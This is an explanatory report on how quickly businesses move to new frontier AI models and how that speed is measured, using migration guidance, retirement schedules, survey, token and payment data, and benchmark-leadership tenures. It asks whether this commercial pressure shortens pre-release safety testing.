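# How quickly business use follows new AI model releases, and whether that shortens safety testing

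## How a company moves to a new model, and how the move is measured

Most businesses that use artificial intelligence in their products or daily work rent it instead of building it. A small number of developers, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, train large language models (programs that take in text and produce text, including computer code) and charge other companies to use them. The most capable models at any given date are called frontier models, and new ones soon replace them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a public list of the company's models and their end dates, includes six versions of Opus, one of its large models, from November 2025 to September 2026.

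When a developer releases a new model, business customers decide whether to move to it or stay with an older or cheaper one. Before the model goes on sale, the developer and sometimes outside organisations run safety evaluations, known as pre-release testing. The developer then reports the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards in a system card. If customers move to stronger models within weeks, a developer that spends an extra week on testing may lose some business to a rival that tests for less time. The strength of this pressure depends on how fast customers move and which developers they leave. Both are harder to measure than headlines about market share suggest.

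### From release to routine use

A company's software reaches a model through an application programming interface, or API. The software sends text over the internet, the model returns an answer, and the seller bills for both by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to buy. A company can buy directly from the developer, from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that runs the model on its own machines, or from an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models through one interface. Any provider with enough computing power can run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and some of these models are available from more than twenty providers. Other companies can sell a closed model only with its developer's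 agreement. Below, "vendor" means the developer of the model, even when a cloud provider bills for it.

In the simplest case, moving to a new model takes minutes. Every request contains the name of a model, and a programmer replaces the old name with the new one. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, a customer with reserved capacity can have Microsoft shift its live traffic to another model over 20 to 30 minutes without interruption.

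But changing the model name is often not enough. Nagvekar (2026), in *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry*, distinguishes the model version from the API version, which sets what a request may contain and what the reply looks like. The riskiest migrations change both at once. In one small example of what can go wrong, Anthropic's recent models reject any request that sets "temperature", a parameter that controls how varied the answers are, to anything but its default value. Software that sends such requests gets an error message until somebody rewrites it.

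The company then has to find out whether the new model does the company's own work as well as the old one did, which no public benchmark can settle. Nagvekar recommends a fixed test set for each application, with typical requests, odd cases and safety-sensitive inputs, and pass marks that suit that application. OpenAI's similar but shorter guidance advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare answers, delay and cost before switching live traffic. If the new model scores worse, Microsoft suggests adjusting the instructions or testing a different model. Some failures cause no crashes and don't raise the error rate. Examples in news.baeke.info (2026), a second-hand summary of Microsoft's guidance, include longer and more hedged summaries and missing data fields.

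Approval comes next, and customers handle it differently. Under Nagvekar's scheme, a low-risk application switches to each new default model, an important one stays on its current version until that version expires, and a high-risk or regulated one is switched only manually, after explicit certification. Even then, the company first sends a small part of its live traffic to the new model and keeps the old one running so it can switch back.

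Testing and certification can take months, and for some customers, so can the wait for the model to become available. Microsoft offers a new model first on its global service. Customers who need their data to stay within a geographic boundary get it later, and customers who need a single region get it last, as older models retire and free up capacity. The notice vendors give before retiring a model gives a rough idea of how long they think a careful migration needs, but doesn't measure how long customers take. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, and OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models.

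### Moves that nobody chose

Even a company that does nothing eventually moves to a new model, because vendors retire their old ones. Anthropic says it retires models because it needs the capacity for new releases.

On Azure, a generally available model normally lasts 18 months. Microsoft closes it to new customers after twelve months, names a replacement about 90 to 120 days before retirement, and notifies everyone still running the model at least 60 days before retirement. There are no extensions. Depending on its upgrade setting, a standard deployment (the customer's own running instance of a model) moves whenever Microsoft sets a new default, moves only when its version expires, or does not upgrade automatically and stops working when its version expires. Microsoft recommends automatic upgrades for customers still in early testing.

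On March 31, 2026, Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and automatically moved standard deployments of them to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had not been available in standard deployments before that day; afterwards it ran in all eight regions where the old versions had been. A count of use by model that week would have shown GPT-5.1 gaining customers who had never chosen it. OpenAI's version of GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and the newer GPT-5.4 models were already out when Microsoft made the switch.

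On OpenAI's and Anthropic's own APIs, requests to a retired model fail instead of moving to a replacement. OpenAI gave notice on June 11, 2026 that GPT-5 and an older model, o3, would shut down on December 11, sixteen months after GPT-5's release. Preview models can be retired with as little as two weeks' notice. Anthropic told users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026 that it would retire the model on November 30. These deadlines also affect people who have never dealt with the vendor. Make, whose customers build automated workflows, warned them in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they chose another model.

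Retirement dates also differ between sellers. One of the GPT-4o versions that Azure retired in March 2026 stays on OpenAI's own API until January 14, 2027. A usage chart from one cloud can therefore show a sudden migration that customers elsewhere have not begun.

OpenAI and Anthropic recommend their own newer models as replacements for the ones they retire. Retirements therefore add to the moves within a vendor, but they are weak evidence of whether customers were eager for the new model, which matters for judging commercial pressure.

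### Four changes that look alike in a usage chart

A new model's share of use may rise for any of four reasons. Customers may move work from an older model of the same vendor, which is an upgrade. They may move work or spending from one vendor to another, which is a vendor switch and the only one of the four that takes existing business from a rival. They may use several models or vendors in the same period, which economists call multi-homing. Or they may use the model for work that no model did before, which is new demand.

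Suppose vendors A and B each have 50 customers and process 400 million tokens a month for them, and A releases a new model. A's customers move 100 million tokens of existing work to it and add 120 million tokens of new work. Twenty of B's customers also try it, for a total of 80 million tokens of new work, and their use of B doesn't change.

| Million tokens a month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
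| Vendor A, older model | 400 | 300 |
| Vendor A, new model | 0 | 300 |
| Vendor B | 400 | 400 |
| Total | 800 | 1,000 |

Within a month, the new model has 30% of all tokens, and B's share has dropped from 50% to 40%, even though B has kept all its customers and work and its income is the same. By customer count, 70 of the 100 companies now pay A and 50 still pay B. These rates add up to 120% because 20 companies pay both.

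Ramp, a US company that handles card and bill payments for other businesses, reports that 43.8% of the businesses in its data paid Anthropic in September 2026, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 55.9% paid for any AI at all. At least 28.5% of the businesses must therefore have paid both vendors, which is about half of those paying for AI. Because of this overlap, a rise in one vendor's rate and a fall in another's don't show that businesses switched. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* faced this problem with the January 2026 figures, when Anthropic's rate rose by 2.8 percentage points and OpenAI's fell by 0.9. It asked whether Anthropic was gaining at OpenAI's expense, and had to set out three possible scenarios.

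A company counts as a multi-homer even if it sends 95% of its tokens to one model and only 5% to another. Demirer and colleagues found that most multi-homing firms in their data put more than 90% of their use into a single model.

### Surveys, token counts and payment records

Few companies publish which models they use, so the evidence comes from people who survey them or who handle their requests or payments. Several of these people have a financial interest in the outcome.

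Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, asks. Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers between June 30 and July 10, 2025, at enterprises with at least 5,000 employees and at start-ups that had raised at least $5 million. Respondents reported what part of their AI workloads ran on each model, and Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each company's application. Its "market share" is thus a share of work in production and not of money. Menlo also put a question that a token count cannot answer: had the company upgraded, switched vendor or stayed put in the past year? (Most had upgraded.)

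Menlo's survey has clear weaknesses. Respondents answered from memory, and only 16 or 17 of them had switched vendor. Even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question. Menlo is also an investor in OpenRouter and in Anthropic, which its report presents as the new market leader. It discloses both investments in the text. An investor can run an honest survey, but its results need a second source. The same applies to surveys by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), another venture investor, whose 2025 report Demirer and colleagues cite alongside Menlo's.

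OpenRouter counts tokens, so its figures don't depend on anyone's memory. Demirer and colleagues collected its public figures, which give an unbroken daily series by model from January 2025. OpenRouter carries nearly every model that companies can reach through an API, including Chinese ones, so its data are useful for spotting early use of a new model. They are much less useful for learning what large companies do, because OpenRouter's customers are mainly app developers, disproportionately young and start-up firms, and programming makes up nearly half of recent tokens. Requests that a company sends straight to OpenAI or Anthropic are not counted. Figures from launch weeks need extra care, because providers sometimes give a model away free and some developers test an unreleased model under a false name, as OpenAI did when it listed GPT-4.1 as "Optimus Alpha". Because the figures are mostly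 totals, they can show use of new Claude models rising as use of old ones falls, but not that the same customers switched.

Tracking how a company moves to a new model requires records of individual firms, which the same study takes from Microsoft Azure. They show how many tokens each firm sent to each model on each day from July 2023 to June 2025, so a researcher can see when a firm adds a second model or drops its first. The records cover only models offered on Azure. In those years Azure sold closed models mainly from OpenAI and xAI, plus open-weight ones from Meta, DeepSeek and others, and it did not yet offer Anthropic's. A firm that moved its work to Claude on Amazon's cloud would therefore look the same in these data as one that had stopped using AI. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft and a third has a post at Amazon, both of which sell access to models.

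Ramp's AI Index is based on business payments. It started with more than 30,000 US businesses (Ramp, 2025), and by late 2026 Ramp put the number above 85,000. Its adoption rate is the share of these businesses that paid an AI vendor anything in a month, so a firm with one subscription counts as much as a firm with a thousand programmers on the API. Ramp concedes that its customers may be keener on AI than other businesses, which could make the rate too high, and that it misses free tools and employees' personal accounts, which could make the rate too low. A worse limitation for tracking moves to new models is that an upgrade doesn't show in the adoption rate, because the company pays the same vendor before and after. A vendor switch doesn't show either if the company moves most of its work but keeps a few old subscriptions.

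Ramp's series also has a break, caused by a change in method. For April 2026, Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported Ramp's figures as 34.4% for Anthropic and 32.3% for OpenAI. A month later, Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* announced a new method that captures more enterprise spending, and gave 41% for Anthropic, up 2.5 points, and 39.5% for OpenAI, down 0.1. Subtracting those changes gives April figures of 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI under the new method, which puts OpenAI slightly ahead in the month when headlines reported that Anthropic had passed it. Figures from before and after the change are therefore not directly comparable. The newest month's figures are also always provisional. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* revised July's spending among the heaviest users from about $7,400 to $8,000 per employee after late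 transactions came in.

Ramp's rate also does not represent American business as a whole. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares Ramp's 55.9% with results from two other surveys. In the US Census Bureau's nationally representative survey, 19.8% of businesses reported using AI in the previous two weeks. In a worldwide survey by McKinsey, a consultancy, nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use somewhere in their organisation. Benaich, an AI investor, notes that paying for a product does not prove that anyone uses it.

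Ramp's token figures come from a different sample, the businesses that connect their AI accounts to a Ramp product for managing token costs. These figures are broken down by model as well as vendor, week by week. Ramp warns that the sample is not representative of all AI spending on its platform, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* describes it as somewhat more technical than the Index's. The sample provides two further measures, token share (a model's or vendor's part of all tokens processed) and spending share (its part of all money spent). The two shares differ when token prices differ. In its first month, Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most expensive model, accounted for 6% of the tokens these businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of the dollars they spent on them.

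Researchers can also use any of these measures to calculate tenure, which is how long a model or vendor stays in first place. Tenure in test scores and tenure in usage need not rise or fall together.

### Three market shares in one month

For September 2026, Ramp's own pages support three different answers to the question of how large Anthropic and OpenAI are among businesses.

| Ramp, September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
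|---|---|---|
| Businesses that paid the vendor during the month | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| Token spending, week to September 25 | 51.3% | 44.2% |
| Tokens processed, week to September 25 | 56.1% | 40.2% |

Anthropic's lead is 3, 7 or 16 points, depending on the measure. The top row counts every business once for each vendor it pays. The other two rows weight each business by its use, which is extremely uneven. Kharazian (2026) estimates in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn. If a few of the heaviest spenders changed vendor, the spending shares would change sharply even though the adoption rates would barely move. Price partly explains the gap between the spending and token shares. In that week, businesses in the sample paid an average of $0.73 per million tokens to Anthropic and $0.80 to OpenAI, so Anthropic's share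 of tokens was larger than its share of spending.

The period chosen matters as much as the measure. Four weeks later, in the week to October 23, Anthropic had 60.5% of token spending and OpenAI had 35.1%. But over the whole of October, according to Kharazian's letter for that month, token spending grew slightly faster at OpenAI (2.1%) than at Anthropic (0.5%).

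## 2023 to 2026: from a year in the lead to about seven weeks

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, and for 352 days no other model scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of skills such as coding and mathematics) into one score per model. GPT-4's lead ended on February 29, 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Through June 2026, no later model had led for even a third as long.

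Epoch's ranking applies current scores to past releases, so it doesn't always match what buyers believed at the time. But Demirer and colleagues found much the same pattern using a different composite score, an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On that index, GPT-4 led for roughly a year, after which the lead changed more often and the gains were mostly smaller.

### OpenAI's share falls from half to a third

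In Menlo Ventures' surveys, OpenAI's share of the enterprise market fell from 50% in 2023 to 34% in 2024, while Anthropic's doubled from 12% to 24%. Menlo's explanation was that some enterprises switched from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it became state of the art (quoted in Willison, 2024, a software developer's blog).

That probably explains part of the change, but the shares alone don't show how much. OpenAI's share fell 16 points, from 50% to 34%, while Anthropic's rose 12, so other vendors together gained four. If total enterprise use grew by more than 47% between the two surveys, businesses still ran more work on OpenAI's models in 2024 than in 2023. Growth on that scale is plausible. Demirer and colleagues cite a Menlo estimate that enterprise spending on model APIs rose from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025 alone. Menlo's shares could therefore mean that businesses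 moved a lot of existing work away from OpenAI, or that most GPT-4 work stayed where it was and new projects went to Claude.

Menlo also asked why organisations move to a new model. Respondents could give several reasons, and 46% named security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities. "Security and safety" is a broad label that may cover protecting company data as much as how the model behaves, and respondents have some incentive to name a respectable reason. Still, these answers don't support the idea that buyers care only about getting the strongest model first.

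Anthropic's gains also outlasted its benchmark lead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held first place on Epoch's index for 84 days, from June 20 to September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini. No Anthropic model topped the index again until June 2026, yet by mid-2025 Menlo ranked Anthropic first in enterprise use.

### Seventeen records in 27 months

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported that GPT-4 had held a long lead. In the underlying analysis, 17 models led from February 2024 through June 2026, and their median time in first place was about seven weeks.

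Readers can check this against a dated list of record-setting models that Epoch AI published later, with scores as of September 1, 2026. The table below merges Epoch's separate lists for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and other models, and keeps only those that beat every earlier model of either kind. If two models beat the record on the same day, the table includes only the one with the higher score.

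| Record set | Model | Company | Points above last record | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 14, 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | – | 352 |
| Feb 29, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 0.32 | 40 |
| Apr 9, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 1.10 | 34 |
| May 13, 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 1.19 | 38 |
| Jun 20, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 1.20 | 84 |
| Sep 12, 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 6.64 | 96 |
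| Dec 17, 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 6.03 | 104 |
| Mar 31, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 1.96 | 16 |
| Apr 16, 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 2.43 | 55 |
| Jun 10, 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 0.45 | 58 |
| Aug 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 2.49 | 61 |
| Oct 7, 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 0.29 | 42 |
| Nov 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 2.77 | 23 |
| Dec 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 2.01 | 56 |
| Feb 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 1.15 | 28 |
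| Mar 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 2.33 | 49 |
| Apr 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 3.16 | 47 |
| Jun 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.77 | still first on Sep 1 |

Between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 there are 16 completed tenures. The shortest is 16 days and the longest 104. The two in the middle are 47 and 49 days, which gives a median of 48 days, just under seven weeks. (Epoch's July analysis gave o1 98 days because it dated Gemini 2.5 Pro six days earlier. The median is the same either way.)

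The fall from a year to seven weeks happened all at once, in the spring of 2024. The three leads after GPT-4's lasted 40, 34 and 38 days, all shorter than the later median. Leads then lengthened to about three months and shortened again, so the decline was not steady. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two readings of GPT-4's long lead: that GPT-4 was an outlier its rivals needed a year to match, and that competition has become much fiercer since.

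According to the same article, the lead "changed hands" 17 times, but only nine of those changes passed the record from one company to another. In the other eight, OpenAI beat its own record. OpenAI held first place for 668 of the 831 days (80%) between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic for 124 days, and Google for 39. If successive records by the same company are counted as one tenure, the eight completed tenures lasted from 16 to 216 days, with a median of 78.

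When GPT-5 replaced o3-pro at the top, an OpenAI customer who wanted the best-scoring model had no reason to change vendor. For a developer worried about losing customers, the changes that matter are the nine between companies, which came about once every three months on average.

That count may understate the rivalry, though. A company may release a successor early because a competitor is close behind, and the record then passes between its own models. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. In the scores that Epoch used in July, both models beat the standing record, but Codex scored 0.3 points higher than Opus, so the table shows only one OpenAI model replacing another that day.

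### The record since June 2026

Claude Fable 5 scored 162.48 in Epoch's September data. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released on July 9, reached 161.06, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5, released on July 24, reached 161.59. The strongest Chinese model of the summer, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scored 157.33. Fable 5 was still in first place twelve weeks after its release, and by then it had led for as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in 2024.

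Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were both available by early September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5.1 first and Astra second on its index. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. That month, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had entered its index in second place and that Google's Gemini 4 Neon brought a small gain over Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

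The record score on Epoch's index has also changed. The website Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, puts the record at 174 and counts 12 changes of lead between companies since GPT-4, compared with nine in the table. The comparison is rough because Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122 and Epoch's September list gives it 126, so the two counts may use different versions of the models or scores.

### First in tests, first in use, first among vendors

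The seven-week figure measures how long the best-scoring model keeps its lead. Most business customers don't use that model, and measures of what they do use change more slowly.

| First place in | Typical time before it changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score, by model | 48 days | 16 completed tenures, Epoch AI |
| Benchmark score, by company | 78 days | 8 completed tenures, Epoch AI |
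| Tokens on OpenRouter, by model | A few months | 2025 usage, Demirer and colleagues |
| Business customers, by vendor | Two to three years after GPT-4 | One change each in Menlo's and Ramp's data |

Developers on OpenRouter move to new models quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model there typically stayed in first place for only a few months. The ten most used models in December 2025 had accounted for 20% of use four months earlier, and none of them had existed ten months earlier.

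But they don't simply follow the test scores. During 2025, models from Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of OpenRouter's tokens at some point. OpenAI isn't on the paper's list, even though it held first place on Epoch's index for all but 39 days of that year. Anthropic and xAI never held the benchmark record that year. Price matters, and part of the explanation may also be that many of OpenAI's customers buy directly and so don't appear in OpenRouter's figures.

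The larger reason is that much work doesn't need the strongest model. Demirer and colleagues found that at least nine-tenths of tokens were processed by models that scored well below the best available on tests, both on OpenRouter and among the more established firms on Microsoft Azure. Programmers chose models close to the top, while users of role-play and translation applications were content with much weaker ones. The researchers conclude that for many uses the extra capability of a frontier model doesn't seem to justify its higher price.

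Anthropic similarly recommends Opus 5.5 for everyday tasks, even though Fable 5.2 beats it on nearly every test the company ran, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes those tasks as everyday coding and knowledge work, which is most of what businesses buy these models for. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic positions it for more demanding technical work. A developer that releases a record-setting model on these terms can't expect most of its customers to move to it.

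Vendor leads last longer still. OpenAI led in Menlo's 2023 and 2024 surveys but had fallen behind by mid-2025. Among the businesses in Ramp's payment data, it kept first place until the spring of 2026. The two dates are about a year apart, possibly just because Menlo measures share of work and Ramp measures share of paying customers. Each source shows only one change of leader, which is too few to calculate how long a vendor typically stays ahead.

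Vendor tenures are longer partly because a customer who wants a better model can often wait for the next one from the same vendor. On OpenRouter, new Claude Sonnet models drew their use mainly from older Sonnets, which counts as turnover in a ranking of models but not in a ranking of vendors. Some of the difference in tenure also comes from the samples, since OpenRouter's app developers can switch faster than large companies.

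Investors sometimes infer the last measure directly from the first. In *The AI Colander*, Tunguz (2026) writes that the average frontier model stays in the lead for 41 days, a figure from one of his earlier posts. This is somewhat shorter than the mean of 52 days in Epoch's list. He concludes from it that start-ups build on the leading model one month and move their work to the new leader the next, and that customers gain negotiating leverage every 41 days.

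For evidence on customers, Tunguz compares retention, the share of new users who are still using a product some months later. Citing a study by OpenRouter and a16z, he puts it between high single digits and about 40% for AI models, with the groups with the highest retention near the top of that range in the fifth month. He assumes roughly 90% for software companies and about 80% for Facebook and Instagram. The AI figures measure whether users stay with a particular model. A start-up that upgrades from one Claude model to the next and stops using the old one would count as lost, even though Anthropic has kept the customer. Tunguz's conclusion about leverage requires figures on retention by vendor.

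Even a buyer who never switches vendors can benefit from being able to, because a vendor that knows its customer could leave next month may offer a better price today. This is the strongest form of Tunguz's argument. However, a model's 41-day stay at the top of a benchmark is weak evidence for it, because a customer's leverage depends on having a good enough alternative, not on which model ranks first.

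### Small margins and revised scores

Benchmark tenure also looks shorter than it would feel to a buyer, because Epoch counts any increase in score as a change of leader. Four of the 17 records in the table beat the previous one by less than a point. The median gain is 1.96 points, while the 90% confidence intervals around the record scores are roughly three to seven points wide. Only o1-mini and o1 beat the previous leader by enough that the confidence intervals don't overlap. Epoch says several tenures would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

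How much the tenures lengthen depends on the rule. Suppose a company pays attention to a new model only when it beats the last one the company noticed by at least two points, which is about seven weeks of progress at the index's recent pace of 14 points a year. Neither Claude 3 Opus nor GPT-4 Turbo meets this threshold, so GPT-4 stays in first place for 426 days, until the release of GPT-4o. Eight completed tenures follow up to April 2026, with a median of about 100 days. The median is similar with a threshold of 1.5 points (96 days) or 2.5 points (103 days), but only about 52 days with a threshold of one point. A buyer who ignores small differences would therefore see a new leader about every three months, which is much closer to the turnover of the most used models on OpenRouter.

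Revised scores can reverse a change at the top. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported Epoch's announcement that Claude Fable 5 had set a new record, with 161 points against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. In the data for Epoch's July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again, with 161.29 against 161.00. By September, Fable 5 had regained first place, with 162.48 against 161.71. These changes did not involve a new version of either model. Epoch AI explains that it fits all scores jointly, so new models and new test results can shift the scores of models whose own data haven't changed. The July and September editions both list 17 leaders after GPT-4, but July's series ends with GPT-5.5 Pro and September's with Fable 5. A company that changed models at each revision would have switched back and forth for no practical gain.

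The choice of tests can matter as much as the statistics. When Artificial Analysis revised its index on September 4, 2026, it dropped a scientific reasoning test on which the best models already scored near the maximum, added two tests of professional work, and doubled the weight of private test material to 40% to make the score harder for developers to game. Fable 5.1 came first overall and led one of the new tests, which consists of long office projects with thousands of files. GPT-6 Astra did better on the other, made up of questions about long PDF documents. It met every grading criterion on 33.2% of tasks, compared with 26.2% for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra might well be the better model for a company whose work is reading contracts, even though it ranked second overall.

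Averages of this kind can hide changes as well as exaggerate them. The best model for reading contracts could change twice while the overall leader stays the same, and a buyer who mainly needs contracts read would notice. Buyers may also care more about cost than rank. Tunguz noted that in July 2026 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were within a point of each other on the Artificial Analysis index, but GPT-5.5 was 28% cheaper to run.

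## 2025: new models adopted within weeks, mostly by a vendor's existing customers

When a rival takes the benchmark lead, a vendor's losses depend on how its customers respond. By 2025 there was enough usage data to track individual releases day by day. Customers usually adopted new models within a few weeks, but when they moved work from an older model to a new one, both usually came from the same vendor.

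### Three releases in early 2025

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked how many tokens each model on OpenRouter processed per day from January 11 to April 11, 2025. For each of three releases, Andrey Fradkin, an economist at Boston University who later worked with Demirer on the larger study, plotted the new model's use alongside that of existing models that looked like close competitors. If customers see two models as substitutes, use of the older one should fall as use of the new one rises. If use of the older models doesn't fall, customers are probably using the new one for work that no model on OpenRouter did before.

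Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24 and promoted it for coding. As its use rose, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell. Fradkin saw no obvious change in the use of DeepSeek's models, OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3.1. He suggests that the customers most willing to pay for a strong coding model were already using Claude and found the new version easy to adopt. Some may also have liked the brand.

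Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, released on February 5, was fast and cheap but not among the top scorers on benchmarks. Its use soon exceeded that of every model Fradkin compared it with, including GPT-4o mini, two versions of Llama and Google's own Gemini 1.5. Token use did not fall for any of those models when it arrived. Fradkin infers that Gemini 2.0 Flash greatly expanded the market.

The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March is a better test of whether customers will leave a vendor. Google charged $1.25 per million input tokens, while Anthropic charged $3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On Aider polyglot, a coding benchmark, Gemini scored 72.9% and Claude 60.4% (without its extended thinking mode). Developers adopted Gemini 2.5 Pro quickly, but use of Claude didn't visibly fall and stayed higher than Gemini's. This may be partly because Google at first offered only a free version with a cap on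 requests, so nobody could move a large workload to it in the first days. Fradkin says measuring the long-run effect will take more data.

Fradkin mentions three possible reasons customers kept paying more than twice as much for a model with a lower score: quality that benchmarks don't capture, branding, and coding tools built to work well with Claude. *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary by the research group MIT FutureTech of a workshop where Fradkin presented this work, adds that trying out a new model may be a bigger burden than it seems. The group was surprised that users often stayed with older models even on OpenRouter, where switching is easy.

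The need to test a new model can't fully explain why these customers didn't switch to Gemini. Customers moving from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 also had to test the new model, and many of them moved within weeks. There must be obstacles that make switching vendors harder than moving between two Claude models. Instructions written and adjusted for Claude would be one, as would a coding tool tuned to it.

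### What a before-and-after comparison can miss

Fradkin's method, an interrupted time series, has no control group. The researcher uses the trend before the release to estimate what would have happened without it, and attributes any break in the trend to the new model. Giving the model to some randomly chosen users and withholding it from others would isolate the model's effect better, but no outside researcher can do that.

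Fradkin names two assumptions that the method needs. The first is that nothing else of similar size happened at the same time, such as a large app joining OpenRouter. That is a real risk because a few apps account for so much of the platform's traffic. In the week before April 11, two coding tools, Cline and Roo Code, used about 546 billion tokens between them, roughly 30% of OpenRouter's weekly total as estimated from that month's daily rate. If one of them changed its default model, the chart would show many users switching models even though few had chosen to.

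The second assumption is that a release doesn't bring people to OpenRouter or drive them away from it. The claim that Gemini expanded the market depends heavily on this. Suppose a company has always sent its requests directly to OpenAI and opens an OpenRouter account to try Gemini 2.0 Flash. If it then moves its work to Gemini through that account, Google has taken a customer from OpenAI, but the move looks like new demand in OpenRouter's data.

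Growth also makes the charts harder to read. Daily use of OpenRouter rose from about 50 billion tokens to more than 250 billion in those three months, or about 43% every 20 days at a steady pace. If a rival had 20% of all tokens before a release and its use stayed flat for the next 20 days, its share would fall to 14%. The chart would show no loss, and the rival might have kept every customer, but it would have missed out on the new work. Fradkin's comparison is therefore much better at showing whether existing work moved than at showing who would have won the new work without the release.

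These problems affect the Claude result less. New OpenRouter users can explain a rise in use of the new model, but not a fall in use of the older Claude model in the same days.

### Later releases on OpenRouter and Azure

Demirer and colleagues extended the comparison to six releases between February and August 2025. They compared each new model with the five most popular models of the time, from 20 days before its launch to 20 days after.

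| New model | Use of models already on the market |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | No visible loss; total tokens grew along with the new model |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost as much as the new model gained; minimal change for rivals |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | No sudden drop, but use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 levelled off |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Little or no visible loss |
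| Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about as much as the new model gained, but kept substantial use |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (xAI) | No change in trend |

With the longer data, it seems more likely than it did in April that Gemini 2.5 Pro hurt its rivals. Use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not drop, but it stopped growing while Gemini's continued to rise. Developers may have left their existing projects on Claude and begun new ones on Gemini, or Claude may already have reached most of the customers who wanted it.

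Grok Code Fast 1 is the most dramatic case. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released it in late August as a fast, cheap coding model, and within a week it had a huge share of OpenRouter's tokens. xAI had arranged partnerships with coding apps and subsidised the price, and the model was free on Roo Code, so its rapid uptake is little evidence of what programmers would have done at full price. Use of Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps the leading coding model at the time, continued on its earlier trend. Neither Anthropic nor Google lost many tokens that week, although their market shares fell sharply because xAI's rose.

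If several releases expanded the market, total use should have jumped each time, but Demirer and colleagues found that Grok Code Fast 1 was the only release followed by unusual growth in total tokens. OpenRouter was already growing so fast that the effect of a single model was hard to see. Some of the apparent new demand for Gemini may have been growth that would otherwise have gone to another model.

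Their Azure records cover a different kind of customer, probably including more large and established firms. The share of Azure customers using each of the two most popular models was roughly flat until OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, then fell immediately and steeply. This is good evidence that quick switching isn't limited to the young app developers on OpenRouter. It is almost no evidence of loyalty to OpenAI, because OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure in that period and customers there had few other vendors to move to.

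The Azure results come from the December 2025 working paper by Demirer and colleagues. They published a later version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, and its abstract mentions only the OpenRouter data.

### Programmers move first

How quickly customers switch to new models also depends on what they use them for. The most used model for programming on OpenRouter changed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, each time immediately after the release. Demirer and colleagues found that legal users also adopted new versions quickly. For trivia and marketing, the most used model was an older Gemini, and these users had still not moved to Gemini 2.5 by December 2025.

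Customers who adopt new models quickly don't necessarily buy expensive ones. In late 2025, legal requests cost an average of $0.16 per million input tokens, compared with $0.17 for translation and $1.40 for search engine optimisation. Legal users seem to have moved promptly from one cheap model to the next. A developer with an expensive new flagship model gains little from such customers.

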